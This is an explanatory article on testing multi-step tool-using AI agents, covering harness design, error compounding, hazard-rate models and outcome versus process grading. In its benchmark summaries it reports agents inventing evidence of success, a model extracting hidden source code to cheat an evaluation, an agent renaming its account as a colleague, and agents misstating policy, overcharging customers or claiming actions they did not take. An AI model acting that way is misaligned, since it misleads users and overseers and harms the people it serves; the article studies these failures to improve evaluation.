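# Testing and releasing AI agents that act through tools over many steps

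## What an agent run is, and the terms used to test one

An LLM-based agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent uses tools to take these actions, such as querying a database, searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. The result of each action is returned to the model, which then chooses the next one, until the task ends or something stops it. Companies use agents to serve customers, write and repair code, gather research and operate ordinary programs through the screen.

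Testing an agent is harder than testing a chatbot's answer. To test a single answer, a tester needs a prompt, a response and a rule for judging the response. An agent acts many times, changes databases and files, and bases each action on the results of earlier ones. Mistakes can therefore spread and compound, as the AI developer Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Testing agents has become pressing in 2026 because they now do longer pieces of work with nobody checking in between. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Those are hours of human work, so a caveat from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, also applies here. METR rates a task by the time a human expert needs for it, which measures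 the task's difficulty and not how long an agent acts alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The loop, and who does what in it

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop of perception, reasoning and action, with a module for each. The perception module converts input, such as a customer's message or a tool's reply, into a form the model can process. The brain module, which is mainly the LLM, does the reasoning. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, draws on the agent's memory and any outside store of knowledge, and produces the next action. The action module carries out that action by sending text to the user or calling a tool, and whatever comes back goes through the perception module again. An agent core keeps the loop running and passes information between the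 modules.

Testers mostly divide an agent more coarsely, into the model and the harness, which is all the software around the model (some engineers call it the scaffold). The model takes in text, often images too, and puts out text. It cannot itself query a database or pay anyone. To "call" a tool, it writes the tool's name and the values to use, in a fixed format. The harness reads this, makes the call and adds the reply to the text that the model receives next. The harness also builds that text, keeps the agent's state, enforces limits on time and length, and decides when to stop. One turn of the loop is a step, in which the model reads its context, chooses an action and receives the result.

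An agent is the model and the harness together, so a test result applies to that combination. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model before it measures anything. A team that keeps its model but changes its harness has a different agent, and the old results may no longer hold.

The harness can also fail by itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed runs. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator agent directs several others. In 26 of the 58, an error from the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attribute 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator.

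### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent that handles refund requests in six steps. The shop allows refunds for 30 days after an order. On 20 June a customer asks for a refund on an $80 kettle, order 1041. She ordered it on 2 May, 49 days earlier, so no refund is due. She also ordered a lamp on 8 June, order 1058. In the bad run, the agent opens the wrong order at step 3.

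| Step | Action in the bad run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer | a0: search by e-mail address | o1: her account, with orders 1041 and 1058 |
| 2. Verify identity | a1: check the code she received by text message | o2: the code matches |
| 3. Read the order | a2: open order 1058 | o3: order date 8 June |
| 4. Read the policy | a3: open the refund policy | o4: refunds for 30 days |
| 5. Issue the refund | a4: refund order 1041 | o5: $80 paid |
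| 6. Write to the customer | a5: send "Your refund has been made" | o6: message sent |

Every tool worked. Step 3 returned the true date of a real order, and the agent read the policy correctly at step 4. But it counted 12 days instead of 49 and paid out $80 that the shop did not owe. In a good run, the agent opens order 1041, makes no payment and tells the customer that the 30 days have passed.

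### A run as a sequence

The labels in the table follow the notation of Wang and colleagues, who write a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations:

x0, a0, o1, x1, a1, o2, x2, …, oT, xT

Each x is a state, meaning everything about the agent and its surroundings that bears on the task at that moment, including what the agent cannot see. Each a is an action, and each o is an observation, the result the agent gets back. The run begins in x0, after the customer's request arrives and before the agent acts. Action a0, the search, returns o1, the customer's account, and leads to state x1, in which the agent knows who she is. Step 3 consists of action a2 and observation o3, and leads to state x3. T is the number of steps, six in the example, so the run ends in x6.

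The state can include facts the agent has not observed. In x3, the kettle is 49 days old and the shop's database has the right date for it, but the agent has seen only the lamp's date. The state can also change without any action by the agent, for instance if an employee cancels the order during the run. The definition allows for this, and for cases where the next state depends on the earlier history as well as the present state.

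The number of steps is only a rough guide to how long or demanding a run was. Wang and colleagues also count tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), clock time and changes to outside systems. Repeated failures can also add steps, stretching a task of twenty operations to eighty.

### Where the state is kept between steps

Part of the state is in the context, the text that the harness gives the model at each step. The context contains the instructions, the conversation and the results so far. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so it loses anything the harness leaves out of the context unless it can look that information up again. In the bad run, the wrong date enters the context at step 3 and is still there at step 5.

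Stored memory, which lasts longer, consists of notes, summaries and records of earlier conversations that the harness saves and can put back into the context later. If the refund agent saves the false note "kettle ordered 8 June" and the customer writes again the next week, the new run starts with that error in x0.

The remaining part is the outside environment: databases, files, payment services, other people's inboxes. An engineer can clear a context or delete a note, but a payment stands until somebody reverses it. Wang and colleagues give an example from a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and waited for 81 turns,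 until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Restoring an earlier saved state of the agent would have removed its belief that Alex had received the question, but the account would have kept its new name. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

Ordinary integrity checks give limited help with the agent's own state. They can confirm that nobody has altered or damaged a stored item, but Wang and colleagues point out that such an item can still be false, because whether it is right depends on its source and meaning. For example, "8 June" is a valid date, but it belongs to the lamp.

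### The vocabulary of a test

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One test, with fixed inputs and criteria for success | The kettle request and the shop's records on 20 June; success means no refund and a correct explanation |
| Run | One execution of the agent on one task, in a test or in live use | The six steps in the earlier table |
| Trajectory | The full record of a run, in order: model outputs, tool calls, tool results, changes of state | Everything from x0 to x6 |
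| Outcome | The state of the environment when the run ends | An $80 refund on order 1041 |
| Grader | The logic (code, a model or a person) that scores the outcome or the trajectory | A script that looks for refunds on order 1041 |
| Invariant | A condition that must hold at every step, whatever route the agent takes | No refund before the identity check |
| Fault | The cause that enters at some step | The wrong order number at step 3 |
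| Error | The wrong state that the fault produces | The agent takes 8 June for the kettle's order date |
| Failure | The breach of what the task required | The payment at step 5 |

Anthropic calls a run a trial and a trajectory a transcript or trace. Kohl and colleagues use "trace" for one user input and one agent response, so a long conversation produces several traces, which a tester has to join to read the whole run. Because a model's output varies, testers run the same task more than once; METR starts six runs per task.

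Wang and colleagues define the task more formally as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is a condition on the final state, I is the set of invariants, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is its resource budget. The agent completes the task if G holds in the final state, xT. It completes the task within policy if it also took only actions in A and violated no invariant during the run. Some tasks also accept a safe termination, in which the agent declines to act or hands the case to a person.

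A second invariant for the refund agent would be that it never refunds an order more than 30 days old. In the bad run, the agent follows the identity rule but breaks this one at step 5. The check for this rule must take the order date from the shop's database, because the date in the agent's context is wrong and would pass.

What an agent reports about its work is separate from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Suppose another customer is owed $40 and the payment service fails at step 5, so no refund is made, but the agent still writes "Your refund has been made". A grader that reads only the message would pass this run, while one that checks the database for a refund would fail it.

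Even the database check can miss an error. In the kettle run, the message is true and the refund exists, but the customer should not have received it. Anthropic's guide includes a sample refund task with checks that the refund went through, that the agent called the identity tool, that the amount was at most $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. The kettle run would pass all four checks. The sample is for a customer whose refund the agent is supposed to process, so a task based on the kettle request must instead require that no refund is issued.

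Graders can fail a run that served the user well or pass one that cheated. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model extracted hidden source code in one task that detailed the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such cheating.

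The distinction between fault, error and failure comes from the older engineering field of dependable computing. It is useful because a fault does not always lead to a failure. If the agent had compared the order numbers at step 4 and opened order 1041, the error would have lasted one step and the shop would have kept its $80. In the bad run, step 4 looks correct by itself because the agent opens the right policy and reads it correctly, but it then applies the policy to the date of a lamp.

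## Why a later step depends on earlier ones

An agent chooses each action based on the text in its context, so a mistake in that text can affect every later choice. In the refund example, the agent mistakes the lamp's order date for the kettle's at step 3. The only clue that the date belongs to a different order is the order number beside it.

### From a wrong date to a wrong payment

At step 4, the agent concludes from the date that the order is within the 30 days. This conclusion leaves out the order number, so the clue is lost. The payment at step 5 and the message at step 6 both follow sensibly from that conclusion.

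The error can also remain after the run ends, in a saved note or a message to another agent. If the refund agent passes the case to a bookkeeping agent with the summary "refund approved, order within 30 days", the second agent receives the conclusion without the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe the same sequence more generally: an agent retrieves a false statement, keeps it in memory, passes it to another agent and then acts on it outside the system. They also warn that restoring an earlier saved state can make matters worse, because the agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key and rejecting duplicates, but an agent's model writes the request again, so the new request may not match the old key.

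After step 5 the error is in two places, the agent's record and the shop's accounts. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when someone corrects only the record. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value, then had two other models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, continue from exact copies.

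In one version, the researchers added a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself, while the grid still held the wrong one. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% when the record was left unchanged. Both versions showed the correct value, so showing it was not enough to improve accuracy. The models may have treated the rewritten entry as finished work, although Pakhomov and colleagues could not rule out that models give more weight to a note from the user.

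A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and varied the actual state of the database as well as the agent's record of it. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept or undid the change, and either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. When they undid the change, agents succeeded on 28% of tasks with the false success message, compared with 45% with the true failure message. When they kept the change, agents succeeded on 49% of tasks with the true success message, compared with 38% with the false failure message. A team that summarises or tidies an agent's history therefore has to check the summary against both the database and the original history.

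Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches on purpose, so the percentages do not show how often mismatches arise in ordinary use. But mismatches also arose unprompted in the AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the saved moments. The agent declared that it had finished in 1,074 of those runs, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered.

### Compounding and recovery

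In the simplest model of a long run, each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single mistake makes the run fail, so a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a six-step task 94% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

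n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the accuracy per step, p, is 0.99, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps. If p is 0.999, that takes about 693 steps. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant during a run and that the agent never corrects itself.

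Neither assumption holds in the refund run. The payment at step 5 was wrong because of step 3, so the steps were not independent. The agent could also have recovered at step 4 by comparing the order numbers.

A slightly better model gives the run two states, clean and contaminated. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability a, and a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability b. If c is the share of runs that are clean at one step, the share at the next step is

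c′ = (1 − a)c + b(1 − c)

The table starts with every run clean and sets a at 1%. The figures are illustrations and do not describe any real agent.

| Chance of recovery per step (b) | Clean after 100 steps | Clean after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 91% |

If an agent can't recover from mistakes, the share of clean runs falls towards zero as runs get longer, but if it can, the share levels off at b/(a + b), where a is the chance of making a mistake at each step and b is the chance of recovering from one. Two agents that make mistakes equally often can therefore perform very differently on long tasks, and a test that counts only mistakes would not show the difference.

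The chain still understates the risk for an agent that acts on the world. Suppose the refund agent pays at step 5 and notices the wrong date at step 6. It has corrected its mistaken belief by the end of the run, but the $80 has gone. The risk for a payment depends on whether the run is contaminated when the agent pays.

In the chain, every error also has the same chance of repair. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of these errors, or 52%, without outside help, often within a few steps. The rate was 55% on the desktop tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks, which a different agent carried out. In 172 of the repairs, the agent gave no visible sign of noticing the error, and the problem went away as it carried on. A repair here means only that the agent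 got past that error, so the task could still fail later.

If some errors are permanent, the steady decline returns. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps, repairs half of its errors immediately and never repairs the rest. The share of n-step runs without a lasting error is 0.995ⁿ, which is 61% for 100 steps and 8% for 500.

### When failed coding runs went wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through real runs of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as setting up a server or repairing a code repository. Automatic tests check the final state of the computer and give no credit for intermediate steps. The study combined seven models with three harnesses and kept the 89 tasks that had a run from all 21 combinations. Removing unusable runs left 1,794, of which 1,184 had failed. A model drafted notes on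 each run, and two people then independently checked the failed runs and settled every label.

For each failed run, the annotators marked three moments:

- the decisive error, meaning the mistaken step that led to the eventual failure;
- the lock-in, after which the agent made no successful correction;
- the first outside sign of trouble, such as an error message.

In half the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12. Among the runs that showed an outward sign of failure, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents often spent more than half of a run on work that could not succeed.

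Within individual runs, the median time from the decisive error to lock-in was one step, so the gap between steps 7 and 12 makes recovery look easier than it was. The interval was zero in 39% of failed runs and longer than ten steps in 239 runs. A separate model that read the partial runs rarely flagged a problem before lock-in.

An error can stay hidden for many steps. In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into the folder that held a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder, and it went on to build an entire website there. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the repository.

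The annotators also assigned a cause to each decisive error:

| Kind of cause | What the agent did or met | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
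| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Carried out a reasonable plan wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

The largest group is false assumptions the agent could have checked. In one such run, the agent tried to create a folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", which meant only that the program was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, created the folder somewhere else and set the access rules there. Its final check confirmed that the rules were correct, but they were on the wrong folder. The refund agent made the same kind of mistake when it applied the right policy to the wrong order.

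Misused information was the most common kind of cause in all 21 combinations, with a share of 44% to 80%. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily avoid these errors, since the information needed was already available to the agent. Testers can build tasks in which a natural assumption is false and the agent can find this out.

Zhao and colleagues also found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. About three-quarters of both successful and failed runs contained an error signal, but agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and in only 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Part of that gap may come from how it was measured, because a successful run has no lock-in and the agent therefore has the whole run to react.

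After lock-in, only 18% of the failed runs stopped quickly. In another 24%, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, and in most of those runs it began at or after lock-in.

All seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and the combinations passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Newer agents may make their decisive errors later or recover more often, so the step numbers should not be treated as constants. The annotators also worked with hindsight, so "past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover in that run. Another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

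### Whether a model errs more after its own errors

The refund agent went wrong because it relied on a false date. Errors in the context might also make a model more likely to make mistakes in general. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain a failure. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

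Accuracy at each turn also fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall had to come from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

Long contexts can reduce accuracy by themselves, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. They gave models a history with a controlled share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, some models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

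Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model) got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Qwen3 "thinking" models, which have had reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, stayed stable in accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the training rewards a correct result over a likely continuation, and the models work out each new turn without referring back to earlier answers.

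Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. Removing old turns helped because the task requires only the latest total, but it could harm the refund agent, which might lose the record of the identity check.

Later work casts doubt on whether thinking solves the problem in general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics and code, with failed attempts placed in the context. Performance fell most in small open models, but it fell in frontier models too. Labelling the earlier attempt as wrong did not remove the effect, and the new solutions still resembled that attempt. This may differ from Sinha's result because a failed solution contains reasoning the model can follow, which a wrong total from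 an earlier turn does not. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers. As the number of earlier mistakes grew, the models made more errors and became more confident.

It is harder to establish how much this matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a mistake may be stuck on a hard problem. A tester can get better evidence about a particular agent by starting it from two copies of the same state, one with earlier mistakes in the history and one without.

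### The half-life model and the evidence against it

If steps fail independently at a constant rate, success should decline with task length in the same way as radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does. He used METR's data, with task length in human working time, and assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next human-minute of work is always the same for an agent that has not yet failed. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success on a task of length t is

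S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. It also predicts that an agent will reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those it finishes 50% of the time, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. METR measured task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From the 59-minute figure, the model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurement.

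Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he cites a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

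The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability that a release usually needs. If a hypothetical agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's own type of curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% length is 20 times higher. A team that needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure it on tasks of the relevant length, because it can't be safely calculated from a 50% result.

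The hazard may only appear to fall because some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks carry a 50% chance of failure in every hour and the other half a 10% chance. Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The apparent chance of failure drops from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although each task's hourly chance stays constant. It drops because most of the runs that survive the first hour are on the easier tasks.

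Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot rule out a hazard that stays constant or even rises within each task. (This is a different Zhao from the lead author of the coding study.) Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the invented mixture, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, the same rate as one run of a two-hour task, which indicates a constant hazard. The two-hour run would succeed more often than the pair if the hazard fell within tasks, and less often if it rose.

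Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no statistically clear falling hazard in any model. In the older release, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard when he compared runs from different batches. The results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five strong models with enough data showed the same signs, but none of ten models did when he kept only the tasks METR had timed with real people.

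A rising hazard would fit the idea that errors build up during a run, but the result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The main assumption is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human completion time does not measure, the same pattern would appear without any change in risk during the run. To separate the two explanations, Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths, running the agent many times on each version, and inserting errors on purpose to see whether it recovers.

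## What a test of the final result can and cannot show

Most test data record how each run ended but not when it went wrong. This is partly why it is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a run goes on. The missing information also makes it harder for a team to find which step of its own agent is weak.

### Why a pass rate cannot locate a fault

Suppose the refund agent passes 70% of its tests. Let p₁ be the chance that step 1 goes right, and let each later p be the chance that its step goes right when all the earlier ones have. If a single wrong step fails the run, the chance of passing is

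P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

A tester who runs the task N times and looks only at results sees a number of passes, k. The chance of seeing exactly k passes is

C(N, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs pass. The formula contains the product P but none of the six step probabilities separately. Two agents with the same product therefore produce any given set of results with the same probability. More runs measure the product more precisely and reveal nothing else.

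The table shows three invented agents that all pass 70% of the time. It gives the average number of runs, out of 1,000, that are still correct after each step.

| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 succeeds 70% of the time, the rest always | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Step 6 succeeds 70% of the time, the rest always | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
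| Every step succeeds 94.2% of the time | 942 | 888 | 837 | 788 | 743 | 700 |

A pass rate contains only the last column, so it doesn't show which step is weak. Agents with different weak steps need different repairs and do different harm. A refund agent with a weak first step fails to find the right customer in 30% of runs, while one with a weak last step makes the right decision and then sends the wrong message.

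The tester can tell these three agents apart by also checking whether each run is still correct after step 3, where the agents score 70%, 100% and 84%. This check lets the tester estimate two parts of the product separately, p₁p₂p₃ and p₄p₅p₆. The tester still can't distinguish a weak step 1 from a weak step 3, so a full diagnosis needs a check after every step.

Testers can get similar information by starting runs partway through. From a correct state after step 3, the three agents would pass 100%, 70% and 84% of the time. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points in failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. Testers can also score the parts of a single step separately. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, score whether the agent chose the right tool, whether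 it filled in the inputs correctly and whether it handled the reply.

The formula assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent can recover, its pass rate also depends on its chance of recovering at each step, so even more combinations of values give the same pass rate.

The same problem arises whenever a team changes its agent. An update that raises the success rate of step 3 from 90% to 95% and lowers that of step 5 from 95% to 90% leaves the pass rate unchanged, even though step 5 is the one that pays out money. When the score does change, the team may not know why. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe this as a common trap for developers of coding agents when a benchmark score shifts by a few points.

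### Different failures behind the same score

Even within one step, a single score can combine failures that need different repairs. For example, three refund agents could each lose the shop $80 by wrongly refunding the kettle. One never opens the refund policy, another opens it but applies a 60-day limit it remembers from elsewhere, and the third opens it but makes up an exception.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these cases with 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value, such as a share price, that differs from the one the model might remember. An answer with the remembered value shows that the model did not rely on the tool. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but need none of them.

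Each task has two stages. The model first receives the question and decides whether to call a tool, and if it does, the harness returns the prepared value. The model then writes its answer with no further calls. Because the decision and the answer are separate, Soni could label each failure:

- a skipped tool, if no valid call took place;
- an ignored result, if the model called the tool but did not use what came back;
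- invented evidence, if the model called the tool and added details that the reply did not contain;
- an unnecessary call, if the model used a tool on a task that needed none.

The best of the 19 ranked models, Grok-4.3, used tools cleanly on 86% of the tasks that needed them. Two pairs of models in the table have similar scores.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented evidence | Unnecessary calls (other 250 tasks) |
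|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |

GPT-5.4-Mini ignored tool results about eight times as often as Qwen3.6-27B, although their overall scores differ by only 0.2 points. A developer could reduce skipped tool calls by having the harness force them, but that would not help with a model that ignores the results. Llama-3.1-70B scores slightly below Qwen2.5-7B on the tasks that need a tool. Only the other 250 tasks, which don't need one, show that Llama-3.1-70B calls tools almost regardless of the question.

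The results are reported to more decimal places than the labels justify. Soni labeled answers by majority vote between a fixed set of rules and two language models, because the rules alone failed some answers that used the right value in different words. Agreement between the three was moderate for ignored results (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because such failures are rare. An error in the harness may also make it look as if the model skipped a call. In one run that Soni left out of the ranking, the software that reads the model's output may have missed its calls. The tasks contain only one question each, so they do not show how these failures develop over a long run.

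### Right results by forbidden or lucky routes

An agent can reach the correct final state even though it broke a rule or misled the customer on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a corrupt success and measures how often it happens on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The τ-bench grader mainly compares the final database with the expected one. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task.

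They count a run as a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of six conditions:

- the agent's actions follow the written policy;
- its statements about the policy are true;
- its claims about what it has done match its tool calls;
- it reports data as the tools returned them;
- it respects the customer's stated wishes;
- it answers the customer's questions or explains why it cannot.

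By this definition, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in retail, and about the same share were in airline. Mistral's shares were 76% in retail and 78% in airline, and Kimi's were between those of the other two models. When Cao and colleagues counted only clean successes, GPT-5's retail score fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, which moved Mistral from ahead of Kimi to behind it. GPT-5 passed all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but passed all four cleanly on only 24%.

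In one corrupt success, Mistral told a customer that upgrading his ticket would cost $69, got his consent and then charged him $209. The final reservation still matched the task's requirements exactly. In another, Kimi booked the correct flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m.

These figures do not mean that agents took forbidden actions in up to 78% of successful runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the automatic judge had flagged and sorted the violations:

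| Violation in a run that passed | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Misstated the policy | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Misreported data | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Claims and actions did not match | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Disregarded the customer's wishes or questions | 11% | 2% | 6% |

False statements about the policy or the data make up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. These statements can do real harm, but a result check could catch many of them if it covered all of the agent's output, including its messages as well as the database. The method also gives a misstated baggage allowance the same weight as a forbidden cancellation, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

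The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models under test. The manual reading confirmed 94% to 95% of the flagged runs. It did not include runs that the judge had cleared, so the true number of corrupt successes could be higher.

Some runs passed by luck. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow her to cancel or change. Mistral agreed to cancel it and promised her a $100 travel certificate she was not entitled to. The conversation ended before the agent did anything, so the database was unchanged and the run passed.

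GPT-5's run on the same task exposed three flaws in the benchmark. The agent refused to cancel or change the ticket, then offered to book a new flight, which the policy permits. First, the task's designers had not allowed for this option. Second, the booking would have met the task's written criteria, which only forbid changes to the old ticket, but would have failed the database comparison, which allows no changes at all. Third, the simulated customer put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as her "yes", so the agent never had a chance to book. The run passed only because this third flaw prevented the booking.

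The three models date from 2025, but *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests newer models including Claude Opus 5, found a similar kind of gap. Its strict score requires a correct reply, correct actions and a correct final state. For four systems, grading only the reply gave scores 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than the strict score. Checking the database as well would remove part of that gap. Asking a language model to assess the reply is a poor substitute for that check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident claims of success systematically mislead such judges.

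### The case for grading results

Despite these problems, Anthropic advised in January 2026 that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Agents regularly find valid routes that developers did not foresee, and a test that requires certain tool calls in a certain order fails those agents. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use tools, gives a trivial example, in which an agent can make two independent lookups in either order.

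The steps an agent takes are also harder to judge than its final result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic graders agreed with people less often about the process than about the outcome in all three settings tested. A step that contributes nothing may be a mistake or reasonable exploration. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that language models struggle to tell the two apart and tend to give favourable marks.

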